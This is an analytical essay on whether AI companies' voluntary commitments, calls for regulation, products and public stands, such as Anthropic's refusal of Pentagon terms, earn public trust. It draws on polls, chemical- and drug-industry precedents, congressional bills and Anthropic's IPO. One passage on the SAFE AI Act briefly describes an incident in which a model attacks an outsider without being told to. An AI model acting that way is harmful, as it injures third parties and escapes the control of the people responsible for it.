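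King and Lenox compared each plant's toxic emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Companies that did worse on this measure were more likely to be members of the programme. They may have joined because they most needed its help or its good reputation. King and Lenox also warn that a shared standard can hide poor performers, since outsiders find it harder to tell which companies deserve pressure when all of them have signed up to it.

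From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, membership had no significant effect, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. We can therefore be more confident that the programme brought no benefit than that it did harm. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Only non-members began improving faster after 1989, perhaps because the programme drew attention to the companies outside it.

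Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. A company might join because it was already finding pollution hard to cut, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. For example, if local regulators in New Jersey push Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but this shouldn't directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They used differences of this kind to study 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership didn't reduce pollution. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7–9% more toxic air pollution for their size than comparable plants, which is more than the average plant's improvement in a year.

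These results are for a programme without penalties or outside checks, which the industry later changed. In 2002, when Responsible Care was about 13 years old, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported the industry's reply to the research. The industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

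Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that self-regulation needs penalties because reputation spillover tempts each company to leave the work to the others. AI companies face the same temptation, and most of their voluntary promises also lack penalties. Like the chemical codes, the White House commitments mostly describe activities, such as testing models or researching risks, and leave companies to report on themselves.

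It is harder to say whether Responsible Care headed off any laws. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of the association's confidential documents which argued that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, we know something about the companies' motives, but not what Congress would have done without the programme. We also don't know whether the public came to trust chemical companies any more, because the studies of the programme's effects measured pollution.

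### Three years of AI promises

AI companies made their promises to the White House in July 2023. If the promises were going to make a law seem unnecessary, the effect should have been strongest soon afterward. A poll reported that August in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that 82% of American voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. It also found that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it and 14% opposed one.

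The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned that poll and favours regulation, asked voters again in June 2026. By then the companies had had three years to keep their promises, and Wang and colleagues gave them an average score of barely half the available marks. In the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

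Other researchers have found much the same. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, reports that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release and that 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. Questions like these inflate support a little because they mention no drawbacks. But Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had people in seven countries choose between packages of policies, which forced trade-offs, and people still generally preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies.

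The promises didn't remove the demand for a law. They may have reduced it, but we can't know how many people would have wanted a law if the companies had promised nothing. The Paris Call is unlikely to do much better without Google and Meta, since voluntary action worked best in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments when the whole industry joined.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% of voters chose a ban on new data centres in their area when the alternative was to build them under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was to build them under standards. The alternative that reduced support for a ban was a set of rules, not a voluntary promise. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a similar preference on advanced models, where mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. A company that fears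 bans might do better to support moderate laws than to make more promises.

If companies rebuilt trust, public demand for regulation might fall. Bullock and colleagues found signs of this, but the link between trusting AI companies and opposing regulation changed when they accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was. Some of the apparent confidence in the companies may just be a belief that AI poses little danger.

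### Companies that ask for rules

A company can ask for a law instead of trying to avoid one, as Dario Amodei has done for years. A promise a court can enforce ought to be more believable than one the company can rewrite. His critics see a different motive. David Sacks calls it "regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules so strict that start-ups and freely available models disappear. Baker described a vision in which Anthropic and the American government alone decide who may use very powerful AI.

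The accusation is economically plausible. Egorov and Harstad mention earlier work in which companies lobby for regulation to keep newcomers out of their market. They also mention a more innocent case, in which a company that has already had to cut its own emissions wants a law requiring its competitors to do the same. Both companies would testify in favour of the same bill and gain from it.

According to Kahn, Amodei answered that everything depends on what the regulation contains. He pointed to the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53, and to rules that exempt companies spending less than a certain amount on training a model or that apply only to the most advanced models. He also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while addressing their particular risks. He didn't explain how, and it's a hard problem because a developer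 can't recall a model once people have copied it.

Exemptions protect start-ups better than they protect mid-sized rivals. Suppose a law costs every company it covers $20 million a year and exempts those with revenue under $500 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so it would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, while a competitor with revenue of $600 million would pay over 3%. Sacks would be right that the law favoured Anthropic over this competitor, even though the smallest companies paid nothing. Legislators could fix much of this by making the requirements grow with a company's size.

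Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. He concedes that food safety rules are probably easier for big restaurant chains and may somewhat limit the number of restaurants. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000, and he thinks the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is limited because building AI, unlike opening a restaurant, takes billions of dollars' worth of computers. As Amodei pointed out, the AI industry would be fairly concentrated with or without a regulator.

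A company's call for regulation is convincing when the law could really pass, when it would burden the company at least as much as its rivals, and when the company's lobbyists don't quietly try to weaken the details. A company risks little by supporting a bill that has no chance of passing, and it can gain an advantage from one that burdens its competitors more. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore more credible than it would be without the law's exemptions for smaller companies, though the law requires fairly little of Anthropic.

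Few people think the rules AI companies propose for their own industry are mainly meant to protect the public. In Verasight's survey, 9% thought so, while 43% said the rules are mainly meant to benefit the companies, 15% thought the motives were equally mixed, and a third didn't know enough to say. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% weren't familiar enough with the matter to choose. Most people probably can't name a law that Anthropic has supported, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would think if they could.

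In the Walmart experiment, people were more supportive of rules they didn't expect the company to fight, which suggests that even a self-interested request for regulation can help a law pass. An AI company that endorses a bill could make other people more willing to support it, even if the company gains no trust by doing so.

### Congress after the November election

Federal law has lagged well behind public opinion. California passed its law on advanced AI in 2025, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, has compared the three.

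| Proposal | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

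All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months.

More than half of voters wanted a federal agency in August 2023, and for three years they didn't get one. That timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that Congress eventually acted because the public had lost patience with voluntary promises. The delay isn't good evidence that the promises held off regulation either, since the industry was also lobbying and spending on elections.

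Both June polls came before the Hugging Face hack, and support for independent review had already reached 89% by then, so the hack doesn't explain the public's attitude. It may still have influenced legislators, who can put off dealing with an unlikely risk until it happens to a named company. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would cover much the same kind of event, in which a model attacks an outsider without being told to.

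Party control may matter most. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both come from Democrats, who will decide which bills reach a vote from January. Yet Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so voters seem to have changed the party in charge mostly for other reasons. Congress is divided by party on AI, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center describes public concern as bipartisan and thinks either party could gain from it by convincing people that it had the right approach.

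The hack and the election came within four months of each other, so a law passed in 2027 won't by itself show which of them made the difference, but the voting records might. Republicans who serve in both the old and new Congress will have seen the same polls and the same hack as their Democratic colleagues. If many of them support a bill they would once have opposed, public opinion or the incidents must have changed their position. If the votes split along party lines, the election is the more likely explanation. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

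The new Congress will also make it easier to judge the companies that ask for rules. Endorsing a strict bill carried little risk while it couldn't pass. From January, a company that endorses the MONITOR Act will run a real risk of having to get the government's permission before releasing its next model.

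## Whether useful products and principled stands win customers and trust

A law makes careful and careless companies behave alike. Customers could have some of the same effect by leaving companies that behave badly, but only if they watch what companies do and care about it. Dario Amodei expects public opinion to improve once AI delivers something as valuable as a cure for cancer. Another hope is that customers will reward a company for sticking to its principles. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 was a rough test of this.

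### What vaccines did for drug companies

An OpenAI employee replied to Amodei in August that drug companies constantly deliver advances and people still distrust them. This claim can be checked against a Gallup poll that asks Americans every August how they view about 25 industries. The table shows the percentages with positive and negative views of drug companies, from Gallup (2015), The Center for Biosimilars and Gallup's *Five Questions About Views of Business and Industry Sectors*.

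| August | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 40 | 36 |
| 2015 | 35 | 43 |
| 2019 | 27 | 58 |
| 2021 | 31 | 51 |

The pharmaceutical industry came third from bottom in Gallup's 2021 survey, even though it had just supplied Covid vaccines to hundreds of millions of people. The rise from 27% to 31% could easily be chance, because Gallup asked only around 500 people about each industry and the margin of error was 5 points.

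The Harris Poll found a much bigger change, with positive opinions of drug companies rising from 32% in January 2020 to 62% in January 2021, when the vaccine rollout was just beginning (Becker's Hospital Review, 2021). The two pollsters' figures were close before the pandemic, so different wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 62% and 31%. The gratitude seems to have been real and to have mostly worn off by August.

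Drug companies also gained some of the goodwill months before anyone could get a vaccine outside a trial. Gallup (2020) found that Americans already rated them better in the summer of 2020 than a year earlier. Perhaps people gave the industry credit for trying, or just felt they needed it. Either way, this doesn't fit Amodei's view that only the finished cure counts.

Americans' opinion of drug companies improved, but many still didn't trust them. In the Public Affairs Council's *Pulse 2021 Report*, 46% of Americans said drug companies were less trustworthy than other major companies, while 13% said they were more trustworthy. More people also thought the industry had too little regulation (40%) than too much (22%).

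Party politics makes the later ratings hard to interpret. Gallup's *Retail, Pharmaceutical Industries Slip in Public Esteem* attributes a further fall in the drug industry's rating in 2023 to Republicans. In 2025 the industry gained eight points, though about six in ten Americans still viewed it negatively, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. After Donald Trump returned to the White House that year, Republicans' average rating of all 25 sectors rose by nine points, so some of the drug industry's gain may have been unrelated to its products.

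The OpenAI employee was right about drug companies. Cures may still help a company's reputation, since opinion might have been even lower without them. Frank Newport, who wrote Gallup's 2021 analysis, says there is little data on why people hold these views, but he thinks the main problem is prices, along with the secretive way companies set them. He also mentions the opioid crisis and the $6.5 billion drug companies spent on advertising in 2020. One study of news coverage found that 55% of the discussion about the industry was about putting profit before patients.

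None of those complaints is that the drugs don't work. A patient can be grateful for a medicine and furious about the bill.

### Who gets the benefits

According to Constantin, the OpenAI employee similarly expected people to judge AI companies on pricing, access, lobbying, opacity, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power. A cure would settle none of these issues, and it might make the arguments over price and access much angrier.

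An AI company may not get credit for a useful product that its model helped create. Suppose a model designs a cancer drug, and a pharmaceutical firm runs the trials and sells the drug for $200,000 a year. Patients will see the pharmaceutical firm's name on the box, and they may hear about the AI company mainly in news stories about who profits from the price.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a different reply, saying that the only way forward is widely available AI. Constantin calls this the argument Anthropic is least comfortable with, and in April the company had let only a few partners use its most powerful model. If LeCun means access to chatbots, anyone with a phone already has it, and public opinion has still got worse. Models that people can run on their own computers are more promising. They would address the complaint about power, since their users depend less on any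 one company. But they mostly make trust less necessary, and they don't help someone who worries about what other people will do with the same model.

Amodei himself claimed only early signs of progress in medicine so far. A drug that AI helped design this year would still need years of clinical trials. Results in mathematics and software come faster, but patients wouldn't notice them.

### Why people use products they distrust

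Much everyday use of AI doesn't require trusting the company that made it. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe and taste the result, or ask it to fix a spreadsheet and check whether the totals add up, without believing anything OpenAI says about safety.

Other people use AI because they think they have to. Axios describes a 20-year-old student in North Carolina who felt she had to learn to use it to stay competitive for jobs, even if that conflicted with her ethics. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That fear gives workers a reason to use AI more and a reason to resent the companies selling it. It could therefore increase use while reducing trust, in which case rising use should not reassure the industry.

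Oil companies have combined widely used products with poor reputations for decades. More than 90% of American households have a vehicle, yet oil and gas had the second-worst image of any sector in Gallup's 2021 survey. BP kept most of its customers even after the Gulf spill. Farming also supplies a necessity, but it was the survey's best-liked industry, so selling something people need doesn't necessarily give a company a bad reputation.

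*Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) gives some support to Amodei's view that the distrust is general, since average confidence in American institutions has been below 30% for five straight years. But Americans haven't distrusted all technology companies. In August 2025, 59% viewed the computer industry positively, just behind farming.

A year later, the computer industry had the largest fall in Gallup's ratings, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. General distrust had stayed at about the same level for five years, so it can't easily explain why a popular industry lost favour in one. AI is an obvious possible cause, especially as electric and gas utilities also fell and many people blame data centres for their bills. But farming was also among the four sectors that fell, which is hard to attribute to AI.

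### The refusal to the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, shortly after President Trump attacked it as a "Radical Left AI company", Anthropic lost its contract. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI took its place in a deal that Fortune (2026) valued at up to $200 million.

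This case is an unusually good test of whether customers reward conduct, because the refusal was public, it cost money, and a competitor did the opposite within a day or so. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports what app users did next, using estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use.

About four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT on the Saturday as on the Friday. Over the first four days, deletions were three times the previous month's average. Claude's American downloads roughly doubled in two days, its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 60% in two days, and its daily users rose by 27% in three days. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend. By Monday it was the most popular app across all phones in the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

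The switch was smaller than these percentages suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in America fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week, so most of the drop was presumably the usual weekend lull. Visits to its website fell more, by 17%. On the Monday, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large, so its 3% rise added about 18 times as many people.

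The subscriptions are better evidence than the app deletions or one-star reviews, because subscribers paid. People can delete an app without cancelling a subscription, and the one-star reviews, which rose by 775% on the Saturday, were free to write.

Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, so they can't show whether the new users stayed. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Later revenue figures don't make it clear either, since most of that revenue comes from companies.

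### An advertisement that did nearly as well

Claude was already growing fast when the dispute began. On 8 February, Anthropic had run a Super Bowl advertisement making fun of OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The table compares the two events. For the Super Bowl, the daily-user figure and the chart position after the advertisement come from Particle.news' *Super Bowl Ads Propel Claude Into App Store Top 10*, and the earlier chart position comes from Fortune. The other Super Bowl figures come from *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), which used estimates by the app-data firm Appfigures.

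| | Super Bowl advertisement | Pentagon dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's downloads | From 63,000 a day in mid-January to over 170,000 on the day and 225,000 nine days later | Up 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday (US) |
| Claude's app revenue | From $270,000 to $545,000 a day at its peak | Up 28%, then 25% |
| Claude's daily users | Up about 11% | Up 12%, then 5%, then 8% (US) |
| ChatGPT's downloads | 2% lower than in mid-January | Up 14%, then down 13% and 5% (US) |
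| Claude's place in Apple's US chart | From 42nd to 7th | From below 20th to 1st |

The two firms estimate different things, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the advertisement seems to have raised sales at least as much as the principled stand did. If the extra $275,000 a day had lasted, it would have paid for an $8 million slot in about a month.

This slightly supports Gavin Baker's side of the argument. He wanted a cheerful case for AI, but the advertisement attacked a competitor, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "deceptive". It also made a claim about conduct that any user can check by looking at the screen. OpenAI and Google ran commercials during the same game, and downloads of ChatGPT and Gemini were no higher that week than in mid-January. Claude had a big advantage in this comparison, because far more people already had ChatGPT on their phones and had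 no reason to download it again.

A company can also win customers with a message that makes the industry look worse. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, called the clash the start of AI's "trash talk era". Marketing Brew had reported a sharply negative response to the Super Bowl's AI commercials in general, but Claude's downloads still tripled.

The Super Bowl advertisement can't account for all of the rise in Claude downloads. Perez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Super Bowl ads mocking AI with ads*, attributes some of it to Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had just released. Ariel points out that downloads of every other major AI app were flat or down that week. This rules out a general surge of interest in AI, but the new model could still have drawn people to Claude.

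Ariel thought on 20 February that Claude might have found a new baseline, as its downloads had stayed above 200,000 a day. That looks optimistic for the United States, where, judging by Lee's figures, Claude had fallen out of Apple's top 20 by 22 February, two weeks after the game.

### What the new customers were rewarding

The Pentagon figures have the same problems and some additional ones. Anthropic had recently added a feature that lets people import another chatbot's memories of them into Claude, which made it easier to leave ChatGPT that week. Downloads of Google's Gemini also rose by 9%, although Google had no part in the dispute, so some of the people trying Claude may just have been trying out different chatbots.

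The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of conduct. The president of the United States had attacked an app that many Americans had never tried, and the news covered it widely. A scandal with as much coverage might also have led curious people to download the app. If Anthropic had refused the same terms in a private meeting, with no leak and no angry post, its downloads would not have changed, even though its conduct would have been just as good.

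Downloading Claude was also an easy way for people to show they disliked Trump, whatever they thought about autonomous weapons. Not all the approval came from dislike of Trump. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised the company for standing up to the government. But the sales figures don't distinguish people who supported the stand on principle from Democrats who enjoyed the fight.

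Researchers could separate some of the reasons people downloaded Claude. If downloads rose about as much in strongly Republican areas as in Democratic ones, opposition to Trump can't have been the main reason. If the new subscribers were still paying six months later, and believed Anthropic's statements more than other Claude users did, the refusal would have earned Anthropic something closer to trust.

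### What the refusal cost

Claude's app was on course to bring in about $11 million in February, after Apple's and Google's fees. A lasting 60% increase would be worth $79 million a year and would take about two and a half years to replace a $200 million contract. This estimate excludes website subscribers, and the increase probably didn't fully last. It suggests that grateful consumers could cover a good part of the lost contract, but not much more.

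The larger threat was to sales to other customers, who had reason to hesitate after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's share prospectus warned of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

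A prospectus is meant to list whatever might go wrong, so the warning doesn't prove that customers left. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings about policy are routine. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July. These figures are extrapolated from a recent stretch of sales and may include some revenue that competitors would leave out, but correcting for this wouldn't plausibly turn the growth into a decline. Revenue may have grown faster without the dispute.

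The contract was worth about 2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. That makes the refusal slightly weaker evidence of principle, because a company with plenty of private customers could afford to lose the contract even if it cared mostly about its image. But Anthropic couldn't have known in February how far the government would go. Refusing would have been stronger evidence from a smaller firm that depended on defence work, though it might have put that firm out of business.

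### Business buyers

Anthropic's biggest customers are companies, and they mostly seem to care about other things, such as cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that many were shocked by how much AI was costing them. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Altman called the concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Two months later, Amodei said something similar about broken promises.

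A large buyer also needs trust less than a member of the public does, because it can run a trial before paying and write its requirements into the contract. The extra protections mentioned in Anthropic's prospectus, for example, would replace a promise with terms a court can enforce. Sevenfold revenue growth is therefore good evidence that businesses find Claude useful, but it only weakly suggests that anybody believes Anthropic about safety.

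According to PitchBook (2026), Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its largest sources of revenue. Their decisions affect the company's income far more than a weekend of downloads does, and public anger would have to cost them a lot of money before it changed those decisions.

### Employees

Employees can see much of what outsiders have to take on trust, so a resignation is more informative than a bad review. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes the reaction to Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, when he said that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". He probably meant it, since he was leaving a well-paid job just before a share sale. A colleague who remained at the company estimated the odds of human extinction from AI at above 10%.

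A widely publicized resignation doesn't show that distrust makes it harder to hire. Hundreds of people may apply for the vacancy, and a company that warns about AI may attract researchers who share the worry. The number of applicants, and how many of them turn down an offer over a company's conduct, would be much better evidence, but companies have little reason to publish either figure.

### Investors

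Anthropic, or at least its lawyers, expected public hostility to matter to investors. In August, Gizmodo reported on a claim that the company's draft prospectus listed the backlash against AI as a risk. Gizmodo contrasted this with SpaceX's prospectus, which contained little about public opposition even though SpaceX depended heavily on AI for its future revenue. Anthropic's final prospectus devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

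Investors who read all this bought more AI shares. When the prospectus came out on 26 October, they were more interested in the accounts. Yardeni (2026), in *US SECTORS CALL*, says these showed a far more profitable business than investors had expected. The rally ended within days, after disappointing results from Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Intel.

The best evidence that public opinion affected share prices comes from the following week. Yardeni's next *US SECTORS CALL* (2026) reports that on Thursday 5 November investors sold companies that build, wire and power data centres, after Democrats had won Congress amid voters' hostility to new sites. The timing leaves some doubt, because the election was on the Tuesday and markets usually react to a result sooner. If Yardeni is right, investors were worried about what hostile voters and a new Congress could stop the industry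 from building, rather than about distrust itself.

Anthropic sold its shares two weeks later, at $83 each. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes strong demand for the offering, the largest ever. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the price passed $111 on 19 November and then settled around $97, which valued the company at more than $1.3 trillion. The price fell 8.5% the next day and had dropped below $83 before the market opened on 24 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

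The 8.5% fall in Anthropic's shares doesn't clearly show public distrust, even though backers had once hoped for $2 trillion, because it came during a wider sell-off of AI shares (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). Tangermann also mentions the industry's debts, Anthropic's losses, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive the week before, and the lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres. Most of Vanguard's clients who choose their own investments didn't buy into the offering, perhaps because they distrusted the company or because they thought $83 was too much.

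Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. After a disappointing first day of trading, they still valued it about a third higher than that, despite the warnings in its prospectus and the votes against data centres.
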